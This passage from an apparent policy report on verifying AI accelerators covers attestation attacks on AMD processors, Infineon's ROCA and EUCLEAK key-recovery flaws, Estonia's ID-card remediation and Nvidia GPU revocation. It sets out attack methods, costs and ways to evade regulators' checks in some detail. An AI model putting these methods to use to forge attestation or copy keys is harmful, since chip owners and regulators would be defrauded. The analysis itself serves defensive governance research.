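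Fabricked requires control of the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, but no physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, changed the network's settings so that some of the secure processor's writes never reached memory. Those writes were meant to set up a table recording which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Without a correct table, the hypervisor could alter protected data, including the data that goes into attestation reports, and the secure processor then signed false reports with its real key. (*RMPocalypse*, an attack from October 2025, had already forged attestation values by corrupting the same table during set-up.)

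The BreakFAST attack requires only control of the hypervisor. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde made the secure processor write values of their choice to control registers that the hypervisor has no permission to change, which let them switch off a protection that keeps other devices out of customers' memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds, and *BreakFAST* (XCA, 2026) reports that it always worked on the two processors tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5.

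Staleus, which also needs only control of the hypervisor, makes the secure processor read outdated data from memory while the main cores hold newer values. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that success depends on precise timing and rates the flaw as medium severity (4.0 out of 10). XCA's *Staleus* (2026) disputes the difficulty and reports a success rate of 100 per cent.

Mior is the newest of the four. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November together with an attack that exposes customers' data. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the Mior attack works entirely in software and redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The secure processor's start-up checks succeed even though the real memory protections are not in place, and a malicious hypervisor can again forge valid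 reports.

Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's processors, but gave up because Intel does not document its checks. AMD publishes much more of its code, which made its mistakes easier to find. The flaws found in AMD's processors are therefore not evidence that Intel's are safer in this respect.

### Restoring trust without revocation

AMD put its fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus into the same set of firmware packages. It gave these packages to computer manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months before it disclosed the first of the flaws on 14 April 2026.

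For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest SEV-SNP firmware version a verifier should accept: 29 on the Epyc 7003 series (Zen 3), 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series (Zen 4) and 5 on the 9005 series (Zen 5). The description of the flaw mentions only some Zen 5 products, but the fixes cover all three generations.

Recovery then works much as it does for SGX. The update fixes the flaw and gives the chip a new key, verifiers reject the old key, and nobody has to revoke the chip. AMD also has plenty of version numbers left. It had set the minimum for an earlier flaw on the 7003 series at 24, so the counter has moved up by five and has 226 steps left.

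AMD (2026) warns that one of the two flaws behind BreakFAST could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. BreakFAST demonstrated false reports rather than key theft, but an attacker who could run code there could presumably copy the key for the current version, and verifiers would then need a higher version to require. AMD's bulletin originally gave minimum versions, but AMD removed them in a revision on 24 September 2026 without giving a reason. A verifier could use the minimums for Fabricked, since the fixes came in the same packages, but this is only a reasonable guess because each package contains several components with separate counters.

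| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw, 2019 | Zen 1 | Ability to install old firmware | Copied CEK | New silicon with versioned keys |
| Voltage fault, 2021 | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Physical access to one chip | Copied keys; on Zen 3, for every firmware version | Revocation of chips known to be compromised; new silicon to prevent more thefts |
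| Fabricked | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Control of start-up firmware and hypervisor | False reports | Update and higher minimum version |
| BreakFAST | Shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5; AMD also fixed one of its flaws on Zen 3 | Control of hypervisor | False reports | Update; no published minimum version |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Control of hypervisor | False reports | Update |
| Mior | Processors with SEV-SNP | Control of hypervisor | False reports | Probably an update and higher minimum version, since the key stays in the chip |

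The 2026 attacks are much less serious than the voltage fault for a regulator who only wants to count chips, because their false reports, like DDRop's, still come from a genuine processor.

AMD treats defending against software attacks as its responsibility because its design assumes a hostile hypervisor, but it sometimes fixes flaws that allow physical attacks too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD said the flaw was outside SEV-SNP's threat model but still released fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors.

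A verifier can recognise the fix by a flag in the platform information, but this is weaker evidence than a new key because anyone who copied a chip's key before the update could sign a report with the flag set. AMD also notes that the Zen 3 package did not raise the boot loader's version number. The bulletin does not specify whether the flaw exposes secrets at the boot loader's level. If it does, a thief who took them before the update could still compute the chip's new keys after it.

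## Infineon security chips: the Estonian identity card and later key-recovery flaws

The Berlin researchers who attacked AMD's processors suggested adding voltage sensors like those in smartcards. Smartcards, passports and bank cards contain a secure element, a small chip that does little except create keys, store them and sign with them. Its makers assume the chip will fall into an attacker's hands, so they can't treat physical attacks as out of scope, the way Intel and AMD do. A designer who distrusts the owner of an AI accelerator might therefore want to keep the device key in a secure element.

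The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, and researchers have twice found ways to recover private keys from its products. The first flaw, ROCA (Return of Coppersmith's Attack), became public in 2017. It let anyone compute a chip's private key from its public key, without touching the chip. Estonia had about 800,000 identity cards with the flaw and put new keys on most of them without replacing the cards.

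### Primes with a pattern

To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*. Anyone who can factor *N* into *p* and *q* can compute the private key, but factoring is normally infeasible when *N* is 2,048 bits long.

Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, because it has to test many candidates. Infineon's software library used a shortcut, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out from the statistics of keys that the chips had generated. They never saw the code. Every prime had the form

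*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where the chip chose *k* and *a* at random and *M* was a fixed product of small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on). No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip wasted less time on hopeless candidates.

For a small example, let *M* be 30 and use 7 instead of 65537. The powers of 7 leave only four remainders when divided by 30 (1, 7, 13 and 19), so every prime the chip generates is a multiple of 30 plus one of these. If the primes are 37 and 43, the public modulus *N* is 1,591. An attacker who correctly guesses that *p* has remainder 7 knows that *p* is 30*k* + 7 and only has to find *k*.

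With real keys, *M* is almost as long as the prime. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the Estonian repair, gives *M* as 961 bits for a 1,024-bit prime, which leaves only about 63 bits for *k*. Don Coppersmith published a method in 1996 that can recover a whole prime from half of its bits. An attacker who guessed *a* correctly would therefore know far more of the prime than the method needs, but there were about 2²⁵⁴ possible values of *a* to try.

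Nemec and colleagues got around this by replacing *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which gives up some of the surplus information but leaves fewer remainders to try. In the small version, replacing 30 with 6 reduces the four possible remainders to one, since 1, 7, 13 and 19 all leave 1 when divided by 6. For a 2,048-bit key, Cybernetica puts the remaining guesses at about 2³⁴, which is feasible.

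The cost depends on the length of the key. These are the researchers' 2017 estimates for the worst case, and the average is half as much:

| Key length | Rented computers | Electricity only, on the attacker's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | $40,305 | $944 |
| 4,096 bits | $366 billion | $8.6 billion |

The Estonian cards used 2,048-bit keys. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), recovering one such key would take at most 17 days on 1,000 rented machines.

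Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) pointed out that renting computing power is an expensive way to attack many keys. It also mentioned a warning that compromising a tenth of the cards used in a national vote might be enough to tip the election. Computing one key for each of 76,000 cards would have used about $36 million of electricity on average, but that figure understates the difficulty, because the work would also have kept more than five million processor cores busy for a year.

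Guards, seals and tamper sensors do not protect against this kind of attack, because it needs only the public key, which is in the chip's certificate. The same pattern also appears in *N*, which let Nemec and colleagues recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds. An attacker or the regulator could use the same test to search a large register for weak keys quickly.

### From a private warning to suspended certificates

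Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. Estonia found out on 30 August, when researchers contacted its Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for the technical side of the cards. According to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), neither the vendors nor the international warning systems had passed the information on. RIA thought those systems were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, and so dealt poorly with a weakness nobody was known to have exploited.

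RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), a notice of 5 September, called the risk theoretical. Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (2017) quoted a statement that almost 750,000 cards were affected and that the authorities had restricted access to the database of public keys. Schneier guessed that the problem was worse than the politicians were admitting. Restricting the database made sense but came late, because Nemec and colleagues had already used the public look-up service to check a random sample of 130,152 citizens and found vulnerable keys for 55 per cent of them. Anyone else who knew about the flaw could have collected keys in the same way.

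Meanwhile Estonia went on issuing cards with the flaw until 25 October, eight weeks after the warning.

Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would take at least a year, since the state would have to choose a chip, write and certify new software, and buy the cards before the police could hand them out. The alternative was to put new keys on the existing cards. A computer outside the card could have generated secure RSA keys, but the rules for legally binding signatures required the card to generate its own keys and never release them. The chip also could not generate longer, 3,072-bit RSA keys. However, it supported elliptic-curve cryptography, a different public-key method, and the flaw did not affect that code. RIA later wrote that Estonia would have suffered much more if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

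Before the suspension, RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* described a programme for people to update their cards gradually between November 2017 and the end of March 2018. The government then decided it could not leave the old keys in use that long. According to a 2 November statement on ID.ee (2017), the state's website for the cards, the cabinet agreed to block the certificates at midnight the next day. The police suspended 760,000 of them on 3 November, 65 days after the researchers warned RIA and about nine months after they warned Infineon.

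Estonia suspended the certificates, while other countries revoked theirs. Holders could still renew suspended cards at a police service point, or at home with a card reader and an internet connection. The state already had a system for remote updates, which it had used to replace incorrectly coded certificates. Cybernetica names distribution as the main weak point, since the system could not handle so many cards at once. GovInsider's *Estonia's digital ID shutdown brings security to the spotlight* reported police stations packed with people trying to update their cards. Drivers, websites and file-encryption programs also needed changes to work with the new keys.

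By 8 December, about 330,000 cards had new keys, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives the final figure as 494,000, which was 95 per cent of the cards in electronic use but only about 62 per cent of all flawed cards. On 1 April 2018, nearly 300,000 cards had revoked certificates. Holders had used about 30,000 of them electronically at least once in the previous year.

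RIA knew of no case in which anyone had misused a card's identity because of the flaw. This does not rule out misuse, because computing a private key leaves no trace on the card.

### Keys made outside the card

Some keys had already been generated outside the cards, despite the rule that a card must generate its own. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher who studied the Estonian cards, found two with similar public keys, which should practically never happen if each card picks its own random numbers. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported that the card manufacturer, Gemalto, had set up the police's machines to generate keys outside the chips. Verifying this took nearly 18 months because RIA did not take Parsovs at his word. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes a separate manufacturing error that put corrupted public keys into certificates, which in one case allowed a private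 key to be fully recovered.

A key generated outside the chip works normally, as does its certificate, but whoever ran the machine that generated it could have kept a copy. Parsovs detected the problem only because the keys on two cards resembled each other. If the machine had generated a different random key for every card, the public keys would probably not have revealed the problem. Any scheme for loading new keys onto chips therefore needs some proof of where each key was generated.

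Parsovs had earlier proposed splitting key generation between two parties. As Nemec and colleagues describe the scheme, the card manufacturer and the cardholder each contribute a 2,048-bit part to a 4,096-bit RSA key, so neither has to trust the other with the whole key. This would also have limited the damage from a flaw in one party's software. Under a chip-counting regime, an inspector would have to take the cardholder's place, because the chip's owner is the person most likely to want a copy of the key.

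### EUCLEAK

Estonia had escaped ROCA by switching to elliptic curves. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code. Roche demonstrated an attack using this flaw on the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to prove their identity when they log in. He did not test identity cards.

The flaw is a side channel in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a digital signature method. Each signature uses a secret random number called a nonce, and the time the chips took to divide by the nonce depended on its value. The library disguised the nonce by multiplying it by a second random number, but the second number was too short to hide it. Roche could time each step by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed, then use the timings to recover the nonce and, from that, the private key.

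The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs to open the device and hold a probe above the chip for a few minutes. The calculation can happen later and took Roche about 24 hours, though better software could reduce this to less than an hour. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment and about 15 minutes, so at least in this case the dedicated security chip made the equipment roughly ten times more expensive but did not increase the time an attacker needs with the device.

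Developing the attack was much harder than carrying it out. The research took two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave up at one point. He made progress by practising on a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, where he could choose the private keys and so check each guess. Once the attack worked on that card, getting it to work on the YubiKey took only 15 days.

The measurements yield one key at a time, so each chip must be probed separately. As with the voltage attack on AMD's processors, this would not slow down an owner with a warehouse of chips very much. At half an hour per chip, one set of equipment could process a thousand in three weeks.

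### Which products had to be replaced

Roche believes the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that runs the company's own cryptographic library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Besides the two products on which the attack succeeded, Roche found signs of the same leak in two newer Infineon chips, including a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and records what software a computer has started. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* lists other affected products from Yubico, the maker of YubiKeys, including the YubiHSM 2, a device that protects a server's keys.

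Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche reported the flaw in April 2024. YubiKeys with the new firmware, version 5.7, went on sale in May. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after it leaves the factory, so owners of older ones have to buy a new device for the fix. Roche expects most other affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, because the library can rarely be updated in the field.

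Roche nevertheless advises people to keep using their old YubiKeys. For an ordinary user, phishing is a much greater danger than a thief with an electromagnetic probe. A website can also look for clones if the device counts its logins and includes the count in its answer. If the count fails to rise, two devices must be using the same key. But an owner who cloned their own device could avoid detection by no longer using the original or by keeping the two counts synchronized.

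### About eighty certifications

Makers of secure elements support their claims with certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory tries to break a product and a public body reviews the result. The scheme grades resistance to attack from 1 to 5. According to Roche, the chips and the faulty code passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for the rest. The RSA library with the ROCA flaw was also in certified products.

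Many of the evaluations covered successive versions of the same few chip families, and a laboratory that receives a slightly changed product probably concentrates on the changes, so these figures do not mean that eighty teams looked for the flaw independently. Even so, the laboratories had 14 years to notice that a sensitive calculation took a variable amount of time. Roche saw this in the recordings before knowing how the code worked.

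Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy. Under the Common Criteria, a product scores better if its design is hard for attackers to obtain, so makers have a reason to hide it, and outside researchers then take longer to find mistakes. The two papers appear to differ on whether the laboratories can see the source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied its RSA library for certification without the source code, whereas Roche assumes that the laboratories have access to it. If Roche is right, secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

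Petr Svenda, one of the discoverers of ROCA, has continued to examine security chips. In his talk *Breaking the Estonian ID*, Svenda (2025) said that reverse engineering typically turned up some weakness. Researchers tend to talk more about the chips they broke than the ones they couldn't, so his remark is not a failure rate. An older chip made by Infineon's competitor NXP had such a flaw too, and in 2021 Roche's laboratory extracted keys from it with about ten hours of access.

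Some evidence also favours secure elements. Both Infineon flaws were in the company's optional library, and card manufacturers that wrote their own code for the same chips avoided them. Nothing here suggests that an attacker can cheaply read the stored key directly from the silicon. A certificate probably does show that a product will withstand attack by a competent laboratory working for a limited time with the methods it knows. A state that wanted to cheat could spend longer and would not publish its findings.

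Certification can also delay a repair. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but according to NinjaLab, Roche's company, the patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when the flaw became public. Customers required to use certified products would have had to wait. Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to test, but he declined because it would be hard to confirm the repair without the source code. Others can now build on the published attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce it in late 2024.

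### Why Estonia could replace its keys

Estonia's cards could generate a new key with code that did not have the flaw, but many other products with the same library could not. A TPM, for example, contains an endorsement key that the manufacturer installs permanently to prove that the chip is genuine. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable Infineon TPMs in 10 of the 41 laptop models they examined. Anyone who computed such a chip's endorsement key could make further keys outside the chip and have them accepted as the chip's own. Replacing only the TPM is very impractical, so organisations had to replace the whole laptop.

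The state also had to be sure that each new public key came from a real card. ROCA exposed only the RSA keys that the faulty routine had generated, so it did not affect the card's other secrets. At a service point, an official could also check both the card and its holder. A remote update provides much less assurance if the owner may have extracted every secret in the chip, because a computer with those secrets could impersonate the chip, as with Intel's factory reset.

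Having one government in control of the whole system helped Estonia respond. The government issued the cards, ran the update service and could suspend 760,000 certificates one day after a cabinet meeting, without asking Infineon or another country. It also accepted the disruption this caused its own citizens. At least a maker, an owner and a foreign inspectorate would have a say over chips counted under a treaty.

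Most importantly, the cardholders' interests matched the state's. They needed their cards to use public services and sign documents, and had nothing to gain from a second copy of their own key, so suspension gave them a strong reason to renew honestly. An owner who wants to falsify a chip count would also renew promptly, because a chip without a valid certificate attracts attention, but might copy the new key right after the update.

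Unrenewed keys would be a bigger problem for a regulator of AI chips than they were for Estonia. Most of the identity cards that were not renewed had not been used electronically for a year, and the state could revoke their certificates without locating them, because an unused card does no harm. If 38 per cent of the AI chips in a register failed to renew their keys, some might be broken or switched off and others might be running in an undeclared data centre. Revoking their certificates would not show which, so inspectors would have to look for them.

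## Nvidia data-centre GPUs: identity certificates and revocation by the maker

Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of accelerator most AI developers use), much as Estonia suspended 760,000 ID-card certificates. Estonia could do this because most of its cards could then generate new keys. The identity key of an H100, however, is burned into the chip, and Nvidia advises anyone whose GPU has a revoked certificate to get a replacement.

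### A key burned into the chip

Nvidia added security features to its GPUs over several generations. According to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 could detect tampering with its start-up firmware, and the later T4 also encrypted that firmware. The Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that checked whether Nvidia had withdrawn a firmware version. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first Nvidia GPU to support full confidential computing. According to an Nvidia article, the additions before Hopper also included countermeasures against fault injection, the method used to break AMD's boot ROM.

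Each H100 has its own elliptic-curve key pair. Nvidia burns the private key, called the Identity Key, into the chip's fuses and keeps the public key. Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. If so, Nvidia has no store of private keys for a thief to steal or a government to demand. Intel, by contrast, keeps each processor's root provisioning key so that it can certify new keys later.

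Outsiders cannot check this. If there were copies to destroy, the private key presumably existed outside the chip for a time, as some of the Estonian keys did. Nvidia also controls the signing root, so it could certify a second key in the name of a real chip.

At each full reset, the GPU generates an Attestation Key to sign attestation reports, and the Identity Key signs a certificate for it. The full chain up to Nvidia's root has five certificates, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Nertney says the Attestation Key is generated deterministically but does not list the inputs.

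The GPU's Attestation Key probably depends on its firmware, because the certificate includes a firmware identifier that must match the one in the attestation report. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the certificates in BlueField-3, an Nvidia network processor, contain hashes of the first updatable firmware and of the firmware that runs after it. If the GPUs work similarly, a firmware update would give the chip a new Attestation Key and make a stolen one obsolete. An update would not help if the Identity Key were stolen, because that key can certify an Attestation Key for any firmware.

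### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The mechanism extends beyond the H100. Nvidia's release notes list the firmware needed for confidential computing on the H200, and on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. They also cover the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which defines the results a verifier receives, still describes a check that the GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", which leaves out Blackwell.

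For Rubin, its newest generation, Nvidia has published certificates for parts that surround the GPU. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* covers the "VR NVL" switch tray, apparently the unit that connects the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. The tray's attestation key is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and one or more issuing authorities below it for each factory. If someone stole one factory's issuing key, Nvidia could revoke that authority without invalidating the certificates of trays from other factories. Neither document describes the identity key of the Rubin GPU itself.

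The larger gap is how any of these GPUs protects its key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of Hopper, reports a lack of public specifications and pieces the design together from scattered sources. Nertney does not explain whether the fuses are encrypted, whether a shared key encrypts them as on Gemini Lake, or which code on the chip can read the Identity Key. Those details would largely determine what an attacker has to do and whether breaking one chip makes the next easier to break.

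The white paper promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as interposers on the connections to the processor, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. The H100 encrypts traffic between itself and the processor using a method whose output changes with every message, so an eavesdropper does not see the repeated ciphertexts that exposed Intel's keys. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which Nvidia considers safe from common tools because it is in the same package as the GPU, with no removable module where an attacker could insert a board.

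### One verification, step by step

Suppose a customer wants to check an H100 before sending it data. Nvidia's online attestation service can do most of the checking for the customer:

1. The customer's software sends the GPU a challenge and forwards the signed report and certificates to Nvidia's service.
2. The service checks the certificate chain and rejects the report if Nvidia has revoked any certificate in it.
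3. The service checks the signature, fetches the reference measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
4. The service sends back a signed result with an expiry time.
5. The customer decides whether to use the GPU.

A chip's revocation therefore takes effect in step 2, but it has consequences only if the customer acts on the result in step 5.

Nvidia can also withdraw a software version without revoking any chip. Each file of reference measurements has its own certificate, which the service also checks. If Nvidia has revoked the certificate, the owner has to install a different driver or firmware version. This is the closest equivalent to Intel marking a security level as out of date.

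A hold is a milder option, similar to Estonia's suspensions. A copy of Nvidia's software instructions hosted by Socket describes a setting, off by default, that lets a verifier accept reference files on hold. Owners may not be able to return to a faulty version in any case. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported, but does not state whether the chip blocks them.

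A GPU can fail step 3 without any tampering, so a failure does not prove that its owner cheated. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the repair, so genuine GPUs failed attestation. Updating the driver fixed the problem.

### Stored answers and offline checks

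The certificate-status service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and each answer has an expiry time. Nvidia's *API Documentation* gives an example, for a reference-measurement certificate, in which the answer expires 24 hours after it was produced. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps answers until they expire or reach a time limit set by the verifier, whichever comes first. If device certificates get the same 24 hours, a verifier that cached a "good" answer just before a revocation could keep accepting the chip for almost a day. By comparison, Intel's default grace period for an outdated security level is now a year.

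A dishonest owner who controls the network could also record a "good" answer and replay it after Nvidia revokes the chip. The verifier can prevent this by putting a random number in each query and checking that it comes back in the signed answer. Nvidia's software reports whether the numbers sent and returned match, although the sample command in the documentation leaves the number out.

Users who run the check on their own computers still depend on Nvidia. The local program described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the measurements itself but gets the reference files and certificate status from the company's servers. A change to those servers can therefore affect every verifier. In August 2025, Nvidia changed the log-in format for the status service in a way that was incompatible with older software, according to its *Releases*.

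For sites with no outside connection, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores the reference files and revocation-status responses on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Nertney had already warned that offline verifiers may rely on stale revocation data. A regulator could set a maximum age for stored responses, but someone would have to bring in new ones regularly.

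The direct service also reduces privacy. Each query includes the certificate's serial number, so Nvidia can see which GPU somebody is checking and when. Intel's downloadable revocation lists avoid this. However, Nvidia's query records could help it notice a stolen key, for example if many unrelated customers suddenly started checking the same GPU.

### Revocation does not stop the chip

A GPU with a revoked certificate can still train AI models. The H100 has an ordinary mode in which its confidential-computing features are off, and in that mode it works without a valid attestation report. Even in confidential mode, software in the customer's virtual machine controls what happens after a failed check. Nvidia's *Installation* describes an option for the verification program to set the GPU's "ready" state according to the result, but the user has to choose this option and run the program with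 administrator rights.

This is enough for a hospital that wants to avoid sending records to an untrustworthy machine, because it can withhold them when a check fails. If a regulator revoked a smuggled GPU, the GPU would fail future checks, but the smuggler would still have the same computing power.

The regulator would also have trouble checking a GPU in ordinary use. In its troubleshooting guide, Nvidia tells users who cannot retrieve a report to make sure that confidential mode is on. Changing modes requires a reset, which erases the GPU's memory, so a surprise challenge could interrupt a training run. The owner could leave confidential mode on all the time, but Nertney reports that this limits transfers between the processor and the GPU to about four gigabytes per second, because the processor has to encrypt them. Calculations inside the GPU still run at full speed, so the slowdown would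 depend on how much data a job moves, and some owners would have a legitimate reason to object.

### No documented way to replace the identity key

If an attacker copies the Identity Key of an honest owner's H100 and Nvidia revokes the certificate, the owner needs a new GPU. The troubleshooting guide recommends this replacement, and neither the guide nor Nertney's white paper describes a way to put a new Identity Key into the old GPU.

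Replacing the GPU would cost roughly $31,000 at the 2025 price given in the draft treaty on superintelligence. The old GPU would still work, but it could no longer prove its identity. A factory reset gives owners of Intel servers a new PCK on the same hardware, so they don't need to replace it.

Nvidia's software rotates the temporary keys that encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but this has no effect on a stolen Identity Key.

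The memory repairs show that Nvidia can still change some fuses after a Hopper GPU has left the factory, but the chip may not have spare fuses for another key, and its start-up code might not use such a key. A government could not easily substitute its own certificates either, at least on the external security controllers that accompany some Nvidia products. These support only attestation certificates that Nvidia provides, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

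### A report borrowed from another machine

TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU, by exploiting the way a remote customer comes to trust one. The customer uses the processor's attestation report to verify the software in a protected virtual machine, and that software then checks the GPU and sets up an encrypted connection to it. As Intel explains in its guide to GPU attestation, the GPU's protection relies on the processor's to establish trust.

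With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could forge the processor's report and run any software outside its protection. They then presented a valid report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The GPU's signature was genuine and its measurements were correct, but nothing in the report tied the GPU to the virtual machine that the customer thought was using it.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain project Phala Network for running applications under Intel TDX. Their two targets, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both passed Nvidia's check while running their workloads without protection.

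Later documents show only a partial change. Version 3.0 of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* can include identifiers for a GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs, but it has no field for the processor or virtual machine. Nvidia also promotes Blackwell as supporting TEE-I/O, a newer approach in which the processor and an attached device authenticate each other and encrypt the link between them in hardware. TEE-I/O should prevent a distant GPU from passing as local to an uncompromised processor. It would not expose a forger who holds the processor's key, since the forger can fabricate the processor's part of the evidence.

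A borrowed report is a kind of relay and carries the lending GPU's identity. A register that counted GPU identities would therefore still count one chip, but could be wrong about which server contained it and what software that server was running.

### The Tegra X1 boot flaw

The best-known permanent flaw in an Nvidia root of trust is in the Tegra X1, a mobile processor that Nintendo used in its Switch console. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched disclosed a mistake in its boot ROM. The chip has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB, and the ROM did not properly limit how much data it copied in response to one of them. Someone with physical access to the console could use this to run their own code before the chip checked any signature.

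Nvidia could correct the ROM's behaviour with a small patch stored in fuses, but only before a chip left the factory. Consoles already sold stayed vulnerable, and Nintendo fixed the problem only in new consoles, which had corrected chips. The owner was the adversary here too, since many people wanted to run unapproved software on their own consoles.

The case shows that Nvidia has shipped millions of chips with a serious error in code it could not update. The flaw does not carry over to the H100, which is a different chip with different start-up code, and Temkin reported that even the next Tegra, the X2, was unaffected. The case also involved running unauthorised code rather than extracting an attestation key.

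In November 2021, Nvidia disclosed a flaw (CVE-2021-23201) in a microcontroller inside some of its GPUs and Tegra chips. A user with high privileges could exploit faulty but trusted microcode to create other microcode that the controller would accept as valid. This affected the signature checks that a GPU's other protections depend on. The disclosure came before the release of the H100, a data-centre GPU built on the Hopper architecture, so it is a reason to examine Hopper's controllers but not evidence that they are vulnerable.

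Nvidia has also lost signing keys of its own. In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows drivers, with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to disguise malware. The keys were unrelated to GPU identity, but the leak shows that a maker's signing keys can be stolen and that an expired certificate remains useful to a thief if verifiers still accept it.

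More of this hardware may become open to inspection. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, including accelerators. Ansari notes that one proposal for governing AI chips recommends such open designs for the processor that would enforce the rules. With a published design, a rival government's engineers could study how a chip derives and protects its identity key. They would still have to check that the factory had followed the design.

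## What it would cost to extract a key from a leading-edge accelerator

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the extraction of a device key from an H100 or any other leading-edge data-centre GPU. In the closest public case, TEE.fail, the researchers presented a valid report from a different GPU and did not need that GPU's key. The lack of a published extraction does not show how hard one would be. An H100 costs about $31,000, which discourages experiments that might ruin it, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* lists the lack of public specifications among the obstacles to studying Nvidia's design. A state that had extracted a key would probably keep the extraction secret.

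Any estimate therefore has to rely on attacks on other chips and separate two costs: *F*, the one-off cost of developing an attack on a particular chip model, and *c*, the cost of repeating it on each chip. *F* can be far larger than *c*. EUCLEAK took two years to develop, but repeating it requires only a few minutes with each device.

### Five routes to a key

Firmware and debugging features are the cheapest route to the key. Some code on the chip has to be able to use the key, and a mistake in that code can let an attacker read the key. The Berlin researchers copied the keys of three AMD server processors in 2019 by loading altered firmware, so repeating the attack cost them very little. Most of *F* on this route pays for skilled people to search for a flaw.

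NVIDIA's offensive security team examined the firmware of baseboard management controllers, the small processors through which operators manage servers remotely. It found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. Controlling one of these processors can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet, but it does not by itself reveal the identity keys of the GPUs in the server.

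Fault injection also needs little equipment, but it can take a lot of patience. The 2021 attack on AMD's boot ROM used about $42 of parts. In early 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented a voltage attack on Microsoft's Xbox One, whose boot ROM had gone unbroken for about twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the console's defences, which included random delays, error-checked instructions and disabled debugging connections. Gaasedelen first had to build new tools to see what the chip was doing, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

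The attack needs two faults in a row. The first makes the chip skip the set-up of its memory protection, and the second diverts it to the attacker's code, which runs before the console derives any keys. Each fault works about once in a hundred tries, so both work about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took millions of trial runs. At three seconds per attempt, the pace of the AMD attack, 10,000 attempts take a little over eight hours. If an accelerator needed a minute to restart, they would take about a week.

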